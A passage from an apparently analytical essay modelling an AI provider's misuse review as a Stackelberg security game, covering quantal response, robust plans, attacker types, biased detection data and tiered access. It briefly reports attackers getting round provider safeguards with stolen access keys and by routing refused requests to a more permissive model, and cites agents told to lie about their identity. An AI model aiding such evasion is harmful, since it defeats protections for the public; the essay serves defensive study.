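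Without that condition, false predictions are common. Guo and colleagues generated 50 random games in each of ten settings with three or five resources and 400 to 800 targets. The standard equilibrium predicted a better result for the defender than its plan could guarantee in 18 to 38 per cent of games, depending on the setting. A different plan had a better guarantee in only 4 to 14 per cent. The equilibrium plan was therefore usually sound even when the prediction was too optimistic, but an agency that used the prediction to decide how many guards to hire could hire too few.

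A defender who cannot randomize has no probabilities to adjust. In *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games*, Thakoor, Jabbari and colleagues study a defender who disguises the machines on a network and can rarely change the disguises. They assume that when several options are equally good for the attacker, the attacker picks the one that is worst for the defender. A provider that has to install one of two filters for everybody would be wise to make the same assumption.

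### An attacker who makes mistakes

Even when the defender can make a small change, the attacker may not notice the slight preference it creates. Quantal response is the usual model of such imperfect choice. It gives the probability that the attacker chooses target j as

exp(λU_j) / Σ_k exp(λU_k),

where U_j is his expected payoff from target j and the sum runs over all the targets. The precision parameter λ determines how strongly he responds to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best target. At λ = 1, he is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a target as one worth 1 less.

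If the provider reviews fraud with probability c, fraud is worth 6(1 − c) to the fraudster and intrusion 2c, so he attempts intrusion with probability

1 / (1 + exp(λ(6 − 8c))).

At c = 0.75 the exponent is 0, so the probability is one half for any finite λ. The provider's expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 4.25 instead of 1. Greater precision does not reduce this loss, because the fraudster's two options are exactly tied.

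In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) prove the general version. As λ increases without limit, the defender's payoff from the standard plan approaches the average over all the tied targets, while the standard prediction uses the highest payoff among them. They also explain that a tiny adjustment fails because influencing a quantal attacker requires a difference in payoff of the order of 1/λ, and creating it may cause the defender significant losses. At λ = 1 and a coverage of 0.74, the fraudster still attempts intrusion 48 per cent of the time and the provider loses 4.09. To make him choose fraud 99 per cent of the time, the provider would have to cut its coverage of fraud to about 0.18, and would then lose about 3.3, mostly from fraud.

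The provider does better to accept that he will sometimes choose intrusion and to make that choice less costly.

| λ | Best coverage of fraud | Provider's loss with that coverage | Loss with coverage 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 2.86 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 2.72 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.36 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.49 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 4.25 |

A somewhat confused attacker is harder to defend against than either a random or a precise one. If the fraudster chooses at random, the provider can ignore his preferences and always review intrusion, where it has more to lose. If he chooses precisely, the provider can steer him towards fraud. At λ = 0.25, he favours fraud too much for the provider to leave it unreviewed, but he chooses too erratically for the provider to steer him. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in a game about protecting a network,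 where the defender did worst at λ = 0.5.

The plan for λ = 1 also performs fairly well if the true λ is different. It loses 2.81 if λ is 0.5 and 3.5 if the fraudster chooses at random. Against a fraudster who chooses perfectly, it loses 2, twice the equilibrium prediction.

Rahman and colleagues used simulated attackers to test how much a wrong λ matters on networks of 8 and 16 devices, where the defender places decoys. The larger network includes identical backup machines, which make ties likely. The quantal plan beat the standard plan in all 144 combinations of network, scoring system, assumed λ and true λ. In one version of the larger game, the standard plan was expected to give the defender −76.92 and gave about −77.4. In another version, which scored the same software flaws differently, it was expected to give −63.1 but gave about −80.

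The size of the benefit therefore varies greatly. In the first version it was at most 0.49, less than 1 per cent of the defender's payoff. Separate tests showed improvements of 46 to 175 per cent, but Rahman and colleagues rescaled the payoffs for each one, so the percentages are weak evidence about the main game. The quantal plan did slightly worse than the standard one against attackers who usually or always made a single definite best choice.

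The values of λ that Rahman and colleagues use also need care, because λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If all payoffs double, the same behaviour corresponds to half the λ. They took their values from experiments in which people played for payoffs between −10 and 10, but an attacker in their game can gain about 100. At the same λ, their attacker is much more precise relative to the stakes than the people in those experiments. This may be why ties account for nearly all of the difference they found.

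### Fitted models against robust plans

A defender can also plan for an attacker's mistakes without predicting how often they happen. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) presents a method called MATCH, which limits the defender's extra loss from each mistake to at most β times what the attacker gives up by choosing an inferior target.

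When the fraudster chooses intrusion instead of fraud, he gives up 6 − 8c and the provider loses an extra 14c − 4. With β = 1, the provider needs

14c − 4 ≤ 6 − 8c,

so c can be at most 5/11, or about 0.45. It then loses 2.18 if the fraudster chooses fraud and 4.55 if he chooses intrusion. At β = 0, MATCH gives the same worst-case guarantee as the maximin plan. At very large values of β it gives the equilibrium plan. The modified plan in the earlier pirate experiment instead protected against every mistake up to a fixed size and none beyond it. In zero-sum games, where every mistake by the attacker helps the defender, MATCH adds nothing to the standard plan, as Thakoor and colleagues point out.

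Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal plan in an experiment where 363 people played a total of 8,823 games. They recruited the players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The game resembled the earlier one with pirates and doors, except that every player saw the exact probability of a guard at each of the eight gates. Players received $1.50 for taking part and could earn another 15 cents for each point they scored in a sample of their games. Two extra games had an obvious best gate, and the researchers discarded the results of anyone who did not choose it.

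The main comparison used 100 sets of payoffs, selected from 1,000 to cover the range from nearly identical plans to very different ones. MATCH did significantly better in 42, the quantal plan in 6, and the other 52 showed no significant difference. In four sets from earlier research, MATCH did better in two and the other two were inconclusive.

The quantal model also predicted the players' choices badly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 sets. Since a wrong λ could have caused this, Pita and colleagues took 15 sets where MATCH had won, estimated λ separately for each, and had 41 people play again. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH still did significantly better in 8 sets and the quantal plan in none. Using only sets that MATCH had already won favoured it, but the quantal model's predictions still failed in all 15.

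Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, reversed the result a year later. They kept the quantal formula but replaced the expected payoff with a simple score:

w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

This is called a subjective-utility model, because the weights describe how much attention people pay to each number and need not follow the rules of probability. Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from the choices of 33 players in ten games. With these weights, adding ten percentage points of coverage deters a player as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. The model's predictions passed the statistical test in 51 per cent of the earlier 100 sets, compared with 8 per cent for the ordinary quantal model.

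If the fraudster had these weights, he would attempt intrusion 97 per cent of the time against the equilibrium plan, because heavy review of fraud would deter him more than it should, and the provider would lose 7.3. The provider's best plan would be to review fraud about 45 per cent of the time, for a loss of 2.38. MATCH gives almost the same plan, and the quantal plan for λ = 1 is close to it. In this example, moving away from the equilibrium plan matters far more than choosing among the three alternatives.

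The plans differed more in the payoff sets that Nguyen and colleagues chose for their own contest. Their experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games in all.

| Players and game | Subjective-utility plan better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
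| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Each row covers 22 sets of payoffs. The old weights came from the earlier games with eight targets, and the new ones from 388 choices in the larger games.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave MATCH the same subjective scores and used their fitted model to choose β. The subjective-utility plan then won only 5 sets and MATCH won 3, with 14 inconclusive. Much of the plan's original advantage therefore came from a better description of what players pay attention to, and a robust method can use that description too.

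A later experiment shows that this description remains uncertain. Abbasi, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, had 167 people collect treasure from metro stations patrolled by two officers. Players could see how often the officers visited each station but not where the officers were, unless they met one. Abbasi and colleagues proposed ten models of these choices. Several used prospect theory, which holds that people making risky decisions exaggerate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. The best-fitting models implied the opposite, that players underestimated the probability of an officer being at a station when it was below about 0.13 and exaggerated it when it was higher.

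In the two-domain example, the provider's loss depends heavily on the direction of this distortion. One of the fitted curves turns a coverage of 0.75 into a perceived 0.95 and 0.25 into 0.37. A fraudster who judged the odds that way would find intrusion much more attractive, and the provider would lose 7.5. The usual prospect-theory distortion would make fraud look better, and the provider would lose 1.

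The evidence for either direction is weak. Adding the distortion improved the fit, but the best model's prediction error was not statistically significantly different from that of a similar model without it. Players who met an officer also lost only time, so the result may not apply to people who risk arrest.

### What these players show about real attackers

The experiments are good evidence that people do not reliably choose the best target, even when they can see every payoff and probability. This was also true of the experts, who were 27 serving or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Against them, the subjective-utility plan did better than the standard plan in all 22 sets, and significantly better in 19. A defender should therefore not rely on an attacker to respond to a difference of a few hundredths.

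The experiments are much less useful for predicting how a particular criminal will choose. The experts' λ was 0.91 and the online workers' was 0.77. An expert was therefore about 2.5 times as likely to choose a target as one worth a point less, and a worker about 2.2 times as likely. That gap is small, but the subjective weights also varied with the players and the number of targets. A provider would need data on its own attackers to fit the model to them.

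Real attackers also differ from these players in ways that could make their choices better or worse. They may spend weeks on a decision, discuss it with others and learn from failed attempts, and those who keep choosing badly may give up or be arrested. But they do not have the payoffs and odds displayed to them, as the players did. They can also decide not to attack, whereas the players had to choose a gate.

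The results also exaggerate how often the choice of method matters, because the researchers deliberately included many games where the plans differed. More realistic studies can observe people with relevant skills. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), for example, describes models for inferring five biases from the behaviour of human hackers. One sign of bias is an overreaction to the latest success or failure, shown by how a hacker switches between tasks.

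### When an AI system chooses

All these models describe how people choose targets, but attackers now leave much of the work to AI, as in the state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. Models of human choice may remain useful if a person still chooses the targets and AI only carries out the attack. If an AI agent chooses the targets, a defender needs evidence about how such agents choose.

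Researchers can fit the same formula to language models, but the results are hard to interpret. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) analysed 1,855 games among seven models. In one type of game, each player receives a secret number, claims a number at least as high, and may challenge the opponent's claim as a bluff. Estimates of λ for five models ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini.

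Pechon-Elkins and Chun decline to compare these numbers with the similar-looking 0.77 and 0.91 for people. The payoffs were on a different scale, and the formula used for the estimates did not match the payoffs in the game the models played. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as the quantal model did.

The limits of λ are clearer in a second game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in the short run by betraying the other. The models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten, yet the estimates of λ were practically zero, which would normally indicate random choice. The models behaved very consistently, but not as the payoffs in the formula predicted.

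Wording can also change a model's choices. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in more formal or minimal language, GPT-4o-mini bluffed with low numbers about 65 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent, while Claude Haiku's rate stayed near 59 per cent. Only the original description used the word "bluff", so it is unclear whether the change in tone caused the difference. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) found that results in cybersecurity games also depended on the personality assigned to a model and on whether it knew the game would be repeated.

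Comparisons between language models and people give defenders no simple correction to apply. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested six language models in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. The models used shortcuts similar to people's, but applied them more rigidly and adapted more slowly when circumstances changed. Models trained to reason at length could find the equilibrium in games with a clear mathematical solution, but struggled when they had to infer what the other player was thinking. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found signs that Gemini 2.5 Pro modelled its opponents in more sophisticated ways than people do. Newer agents may choose more precisely still, particularly if they can calculate expected payoffs with software.

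Rigid behaviour could make losses more variable even if the average stays the same. Suppose 100 people each face the provider's equilibrium plan and break the tie independently, choosing each domain half the time. The total loss will probably be close to 425. If 100 copies of one AI agent all break the tie the same way, the expected total is 100 if they choose fraud and 750 if they choose intrusion.

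Research on traps for AI attackers provides evidence from more realistic tasks. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which agents kept acting on traps after identifying them as traps. This error differs from misjudging a small difference in payoff, and raising λ would not model an attacker that avoids it. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare a system that has traps with an equally secure one that doesn't, so it is hard to tell how much the traps contribute.

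An agent's behaviour may also reveal which model runs it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) identified the right model from behaviour in 81 per cent of ordinary test runs and 77 per cent of runs in which the agent was told to lie about its identity. A small deployment also recorded real attack attempts, including some by agents the researchers had not considered when designing the traps. Defenders might identify models from behaviour to collect separate data on each one's choices, although the same model could behave differently under another operator's instructions.

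There is little evidence on how AI attackers choose targets. The experiments with bluffing, cooperation and rock-paper-scissors do not make a model choose among several targets with known odds of review, as the fraudster does. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) comes closer, with language models as leader and follower and targeted phishing as its example, but it is theoretical and has no field data. Reports of real AI-run attacks could help if they recorded which targets an agent considered and rejected, and what it knew about the defences. A list of victims alone would not be enough to estimate λ.

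A provider could instead plan for the observed frequency of each kind of misuse, as in the earlier example of a steady stream of incidents. If 8 per cent of AI agents' attempts were intrusion, the provider would lose 0.8 on average by reviewing fraud every day. But if a new prompt raised that share to 65 per cent, as rewording the prompt did for GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing, the same plan would lose it 6.5 on average.

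## More than one kind of attacker

So far the provider has faced only fraudsters. Now suppose that a share p of its attackers are "intruders", who gain 6 from an unreviewed intrusion and 2 from an unreviewed fraud, the reverse of a fraudster's payoffs. The rest are still fraudsters. The provider can't tell which kind it faces until the attack comes, so it needs one plan for both.

### A single plan for two types

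If c is again the coverage of fraud, an intruder expects 6c from intrusion and 2(1 − c) from fraud, so he chooses intrusion when c is above 0.25. The fraudster chooses fraud when c is below 0.75. These two thresholds divide the provider's possible plans into three ranges.

| Coverage of fraud | Fraudster attacks | Intruder attacks | Provider's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | fraud | fraud | 4(1 − c) |
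| 0.25 to 0.75 | fraud | intrusion | 4(1 − p)(1 − c) + 10pc |
| Above 0.75 | intrusion | intrusion | 10c |

Within each range of c, neither type changes target, so the loss is a straight line in c and is lowest at one end. In the middle range, the loss is 4(1 − p) + (14p − 4)c. If p is below 2/7, this falls as c rises, so the best plan is c = 0.75, the plan for fraudsters alone, with a loss of 1 + 6.5p. If p is above 2/7, it rises with c, so the best plan is c = 0.25, the plan for intruders alone, with a loss of 3 − 0.5p. No c in the outer ranges gives a lower loss.

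The same method works for any Bayesian Stackelberg game. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the leader's plans into regions in which every type keeps the same best response. The leader's payoff is linear within each region but can jump at a boundary, as the provider's loss does at 0.75. Many combinations of responses cannot occur under any plan. In the example, for the fraudster to attack intrusion while the intruder attacks fraud, c would have to be both above 0.75 and below 0.25.

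Checking the regions one by one becomes laborious with many targets and types. Paruchuri and colleagues' method for airport schedules uses a standard optimization program instead. For each type, the program has one yes-or-no variable per target and requires exactly one "yes", which marks the target that type attacks. Further constraints ensure that this target is worth at least as much to that type as any other. The program searches for the coverages and choices that give the defender the best average payoff, weighting each type by its prior probability. With 50 targets and three types, there are 50³ = 125,000 combinations of responses, but the program needs only 150 yes-or-no variables.

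The problem is still NP-hard, so the time needed to solve it can grow very quickly with the size of the game, but games of moderate size can be solved in practice. *VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) uses the method to direct AI agents that search the Linux kernel for security flaws. The paper's largest example, with 500 files, 50 attack paths and three types of attacker, takes less than five seconds to solve.

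Attackers in Mishra's game are well-resourced groups, opportunists or insiders, and the probability of each type is simply an input. Per unit of budget, the system found 1.4 times as many flaws, weighted by severity, as AI agents working without the game. But the main test used 847 known flaws and no live attackers, so it gives no evidence about whether real attackers fall into these types or in what proportions.

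A defender who plans for an average attacker can underestimate the loss and miss a better plan. If fraudsters and intruders are equally common, the average attacker gains 4 from either domain, and the best plan in the one-type game is even coverage, with a predicted loss of 2. But no attacker has those average payoffs. Half choose fraud and half choose intrusion, so the real loss is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. The best plan for the two types loses 2.75.

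### How much the prior matters

A provider that raises its estimate of the share of intruders from 25 to 30 per cent should switch from reviewing fraud three days out of four to reviewing intrusion three days out of four.

| Share of intruders | Loss with fraud coverage 0.75 | Loss with fraud coverage 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 1.65 | 2.95 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 28.6% (2/7) | 2.86 | 2.86 |
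| 40% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The two plans do equally well when the share is 2/7, the point where the recommendation changes, so choosing the wrong plan does little harm near that point. It adds 0.07 to the provider's loss for every percentage point between the true share and 2/7. A provider that assumes 25 per cent when the true share is 30 per cent loses only 0.1 more than it had to.

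Larger errors are much worse in one direction than in the other. If the provider plans for fraudsters and everyone turns out to be an intruder, it loses 5 more than necessary. If it plans for intruders and everyone is a fraudster, it loses 2 more. A provider with only a vague idea of p therefore has some reason to favour reviewing intrusion, even if it thinks that fraudsters are the majority. (The maximin plan needs no prior and loses 2.86 whatever the mix.)

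The main difficulty with the prior is that a provider doesn't get a random sample of its attackers. Chance error matters less, because a larger sample reduces it. Suppose that 20 per cent of attackers are intruders. If the provider identified a random sample of 20 attackers, it would have about a 20 per cent chance of finding six or more intruders and choosing the wrong plan. With a random sample of 100, the chance of choosing the wrong plan would be about 2 per cent.

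### Who misuses AI

Providers' threat reports are the best public evidence about attackers, and they describe a far more varied group than the novices in the uplift model. Anthropic's report on the operations it disrupted up to August 2026 includes the following.

| Actor | Aim | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to Russia | Military and diplomatic secrets | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware when security products detected it |
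| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Money | Stole data from companies and demanded payment for not publishing it |
| One French-speaking activist | Exposing a political movement's members | Broke into at least 14 organizations and built a search engine for the stolen data |
| French advertising agency | Fees from clients | Filled about 70 fake news sites |
| Engineers in northern Yemen | Guided rockets and missiles | Wrote guidance software |
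| Virologist outside the United States | Research on bird flu in mammals | Planned experiments and analysed data |

These people would value a successful attack very differently. The espionage group wants particular secrets, and money would be a poor substitute. The advertising agency took opposite political positions for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying, so its payoffs could change with its next client. Anthropic doesn't claim that the virologist meant any harm. Research that could help create a dangerous virus can also help people recognize one early, and a provider may consider the work too risky even if the researcher means well.

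The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers ten cases, including a scam built on fake online tasks, deceptive job applications and political comment spam. The October 2025 edition adds an organized crime network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to make its existing scams more efficient. Much of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and covert influence operations.

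Skill is no longer much help in telling different kinds of attackers apart. In Anthropic's cases, an activist working alone, a criminal group and a state espionage operator all ran campaigns against many victims with similar methods. Anthropic estimates that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It now considers intent the main difference between criminal and state-sponsored groups. Intent determines an attacker's payoffs, but it is harder to observe than skill.

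Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28. The number of techniques a user asked for was no better a guide to risk. The user with the highest score, the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users. It stood out because its AI agent carried out successive stages of the attack on its own.

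The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. These risk levels describe how worrying an account's activity is, but not what the user would do under a different review plan, so they are not attacker types in the game's sense. The rise still shows how quickly a population can change. If the share of intruders rose by the same 23 percentage points, from 10 to 33 per cent, the provider's best plan would reverse within a year.

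### Why detected cases make a poor prior

Counting the cases in such reports would give a provider a poor prior. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, six weapons-related cases and five biological ones, but it chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. A provider can therefore infer almost nothing from these counts about how common each kind of misuse is. Guru and colleagues' larger set is also selective. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

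A provider's private records aren't limited to cases that get published, but they still depend on where its reviewers looked. Suppose that 60 fraudsters and 40 intruders attack a provider that reviews for fraud 75 per cent of the time and for intrusion the other 25 per cent. On average, it catches 45 frauds and 10 intrusions, so intruders make up only 18 per cent of detected cases, though they are 40 per cent of attackers. Because 18 per cent is well below 2/7, the records appear to support the provider's plan, and it keeps losing 3.6 per attack when it could lose 2.8.

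If the provider had started with the opposite plan, it would have caught 15 frauds and 30 intrusions, and concluded that two thirds of its attackers were intruders. For any true share between about 12 and 55 per cent, each plan produces records that seem to justify it. Two providers with identical attackers could therefore follow opposite plans for years.

The provider can correct for this by dividing the number of cases in each domain by that domain's coverage. In the first scenario, 45/0.75 = 60 and 10/0.25 = 40, which recovers the true mix. But the correction assumes that reviewers recognize every attack they read. If they recognize only half the intrusions, the corrected share of intruders is 25 per cent, and the provider still chooses the wrong plan.

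Reviewers probably miss some kinds of attacker more often than others. Anthropic observes, in discussing biology, that openly stated malicious intent is often a sign of a less sophisticated actor, because a more sophisticated one can make each request look legitimate. The engineers in Yemen split their work across sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. A Russian procurement manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, each unremarkable on its own. Careless attackers are therefore likely to be overrepresented among detected cases.

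Other distortions come from how cases reach the provider and what it counts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as ways it finds suspicious activity, and each will find some kinds of case more readily than others. The investigation of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, for example, began with a tip from outside researchers. The number of accounts may also differ from the number of attackers. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, while eight of the nine accounts belonging to a group building military drones were used only for ordinary freelance work. An attacker using a stolen access key may not appear as a separate user, because his traffic mixes with that of the key's owner.

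No provider sees everything its attackers do, either. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and some actors use different AI models at different stages. A group that plans intrusions with one company's model and writes scam messages with another's would look like an intruder to the first company and a fraudster to the second.

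The provider could remove some of these biases with a random audit, in which reviewers read a sample of all its traffic, whether or not the filter flagged it. But attacks are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten, too few to show reliably whether the share of intruders is above or below 2/7. The audit would also miss any attacks the reviewers failed to recognize. It would still help the provider find out whether its usual records were badly wrong.

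### Separating types with tiered access

A provider can try to change what each type can do instead of estimating the mix. Under tiered access, everyone can use a heavily restricted version of the model, and only approved users get a less restricted one. Guru and colleagues describe such a scheme at Anthropic. Safeguards on its most capable models automatically block prohibited requests, such as help with developing ransomware. Riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence go through a verification programme, so that people who protect computer systems can keep using the models for their work.

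In the two-domain example, suppose the open version never helps with intrusion, and access to the restricted version costs an attacker k, perhaps for a false identity. The review team still divides its time between fraud and intrusion. An intruder now gains 6c − k from intrusion and 2(1 − c) from fraud, so he chooses fraud when c is at most (2 + k)/8.

| Cost of getting access | Highest fraud coverage at which intruders choose fraud | Provider's loss if 40% are intruders |
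|---|---|---|
| No tiers | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

With an access cost of 2 or 4, every attacker in the table chooses fraud. The provider can then predict its loss from these plans without knowing the exact share of intruders, but it still needs to know the access cost, k. If it reviews fraud 75 per cent of the time because it thinks access costs 4, but access costs 3, intruders go back to intrusion and the loss is 3.6. The provider would lose less with no tiers and the right plan for the mix.

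Some attackers have found easy ways to get access. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report worked for a month using only stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. A key stolen from an approved organization could also loosen the restrictions on the attacker, since the provider would take the attacker for a trusted customer. But a Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model and failed every time.

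Restrictions can also limit what an attacker gets even when they don't keep him out. The bird flu researcher used only two of Anthropic's weaker models because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones, and Anthropic judged that the help he received was mostly clerical. Another group built a platform for virologists that checked for requests Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. Such rerouting reduces the provider's own loss but may not make the public any safer.

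Verification is better at identifying who has a professional reason for dangerous requests than at judging what a qualified person intends. The scientists in Anthropic's biological cases worked at real institutions, and some might have passed a credential check. Even so, Anthropic concludes that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because classifiers cannot reliably tell harmful purposes from beneficial ones when the technical work is the same. A provider with such a programme still needs a prior for each tier, and the attackers in the restricted tier will tend to be those best at looking legitimate.

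### Attackers who do several things at once

Each type of attacker in the example attacks once and chooses one domain. Real groups often combine domains. One ShinyHunters affiliate stole data by breaking into companies and also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. The Russian-speaking group that wanted the unreleased model had one automated system for breaking into websites and another for opening fraudulent accounts. It also attacked about thirty AI companies within about four days.

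If a group attempts intrusion and fraud on the same day, the review team can stop only one, so the other always gets through. The expected loss is therefore 4 + 6c, the same as against an attacker who knows the day's assignment. With the fraudster plan, this is 8.5, whereas the one-attack model predicted 1. Again, the provider does best to review intrusion every day, with a loss of 4.

Adding a third type of attacker to the game for groups like this would fix the formula, but the provider would have another share to estimate. The sum may also be too low, because data stolen in an intrusion can make later frauds more convincing, so that the two attacks do more damage together than separately.

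The model leaves out one disadvantage for a group that attacks both domains, which is that the team is certain to read one of the attacks. If the team can trace that attack to the group's other accounts and close them before the second attack does any harm, the provider loses nothing. Doing this half the time would cut the expected loss from 8.5 to 4.25. Anthropic says that in its weapons cases it banned every account it could link to the actor. Linking accounts may therefore help more against these groups than any change in how the team divides its time, although a stolen key or a reseller makes the link harder to find.

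Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* that most models in the field give each attacker one target and a fixed capacity. They let the number of simultaneous attacks vary, as it might when a hacker gains control of more machines or a poacher sets more snares. In their model, an attacker who can make three attacks picks the three targets with the highest expected gains, and the defender's losses add up. This covers the group in the example, but not attacks that reinforce each other. It also doesn't cover an attacker who decides how many attacks to risk, because the number is fixed before he chooses targets.

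### Learning the mix from past attacks

A provider that faces attackers every day can revise its plan as it goes. Researchers judge methods for doing this by their regret, the total amount by which the defender does worse than the best fixed plan would have done. For many methods, regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

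The example shows where this rate comes from. Suppose the provider identifies the types of 100 randomly chosen attackers, then picks the better of its two plans based on what it finds. It is likely to pick the wrong plan only when p is close to 2/7, where the wrong plan is little worse than the right one. Whatever the true share, the expected loss from a wrong choice is at most about 0.05 per attack. With 400 attackers, it is at most about 0.03.

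Recent results differ in what the defender must know at the start and what it finds out after each attack.

| Work | Known at the start | Seen after each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnat and colleagues | Payoffs of every type | Types, or only the attacks | Regret of about √T |
| Bollini and colleagues | Nothing about attackers' payoffs | Types and attacks | Regret of about √T |
| Bollini and colleagues | Nothing about attackers' payoffs | Only the attacks | No useful guarantee |
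| Chen and colleagues | Payoffs of every type | Types and capacities, or only the total result | Regret of √T, even if the mix changes arbitrarily |

The two results from Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, matter most for a provider, because it knows least about its attackers' payoffs. They prove the negative result by constructing a large family of games that look identical to the defender except under a few plans. In each game, a different small set of plans benefits the defender and all other plans produce the same attacks, so the defender can only keep trying plans until it finds the right set. If each payoff is a 32-bit number, the defender's regret can reach the order of 2⁶⁴.

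This result is about the hardest games. The two-domain example is much easier, since the provider could find the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 by trying different coverages, at some loss. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee that a defender will learn a good plan just by watching what people attack. The guarantee does hold if the defender also learns each attacker's type. In practice that means investigating who was behind each attack and what they wanted, but Anthropic attributes cases only "where the evidence allows".

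All these guarantees also require the defender to get some feedback after every round, even when it protected the wrong target. But a provider may never hear about an intrusion planned in traffic that nobody read. Its data then again cover only the cases it detected, and a learning method can settle on the wrong plan while its estimates appear increasingly certain.

Personnat and colleagues also assume that the mix of types stays constant and that attackers consider only the current round. Chen and colleagues don't assume a constant mix. But in both models, every attacker chooses the best target for his type each time, whereas someone who plans to attack the same provider again may have a reason to pass up the best target.

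### Attackers who pose as another type

If the provider learns from attacks, an attacker can try to mislead it. Suppose that the provider faces one intruder, who attacks many times. If he attempts intrusion from the start, the provider eventually reviews intrusion 75 per cent of the time, so he gains 1.5 per attack and the provider loses 2.5. If he attempts only fraud while the provider is learning, it takes him for a fraudster and reviews fraud 75 per cent of the time and intrusion only 25 per cent. When he then switches to intrusion, his gain per attack rises to 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, and the provider's loss rises to 7.5.

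A provider that keeps learning will notice the switch, so the deception can't last. Suppose it sees every attack and estimates the share of intruders from its full history. After posing for 100 attacks, the intruder can make about 40 intrusion attempts before they pass 2/7 of the total and the provider changes its plan. He loses 1 per attack by posing, because fraud earns him only 0.5 while he pretends. He therefore gives up 100 to gain 40 × 3 = 120, a net gain of only 20. The provider's average loss over all 140 attacks is 2.86, not much more than the 2.5 it would have lost to an honest intruder. The danger is greater if a single successful intrusion would be a disaster, because then the attacker needs only one opening.

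Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, study a more patient attacker, who never drops the pretence. They leave out the kind of switch just described because it would alert the defender. Even so, the attacker can gain by choosing carefully whom to imitate. They prove that his best choice always leads the defender to learn its maximin plan, which it could have calculated without any information about him. Usually he can do this by pretending to be purely hostile, so that whatever hurts the defender seems to please him.

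The example shows why he can't do better. The provider can always hold its loss to 2.86 with the maximin plan, so no plan it learns will have a higher predicted loss. The prediction is correct as long as the attacker stays in role. If he attacks fraud, the provider's loss, 4(1 − c), is at most 2.86, so c is at least 2/7. A fraudster can therefore gain at most 6 × 5/7 ≈ 4.29.

| True type | Gain if honest | Gain if posing as purely hostile | Provider's loss if honest | Provider's loss if he poses |
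|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | 1.5 | 4.29 | 1 | 2.86 |
| Intruder | 1.5 | 1.71 | 2.5 | 2.86 |

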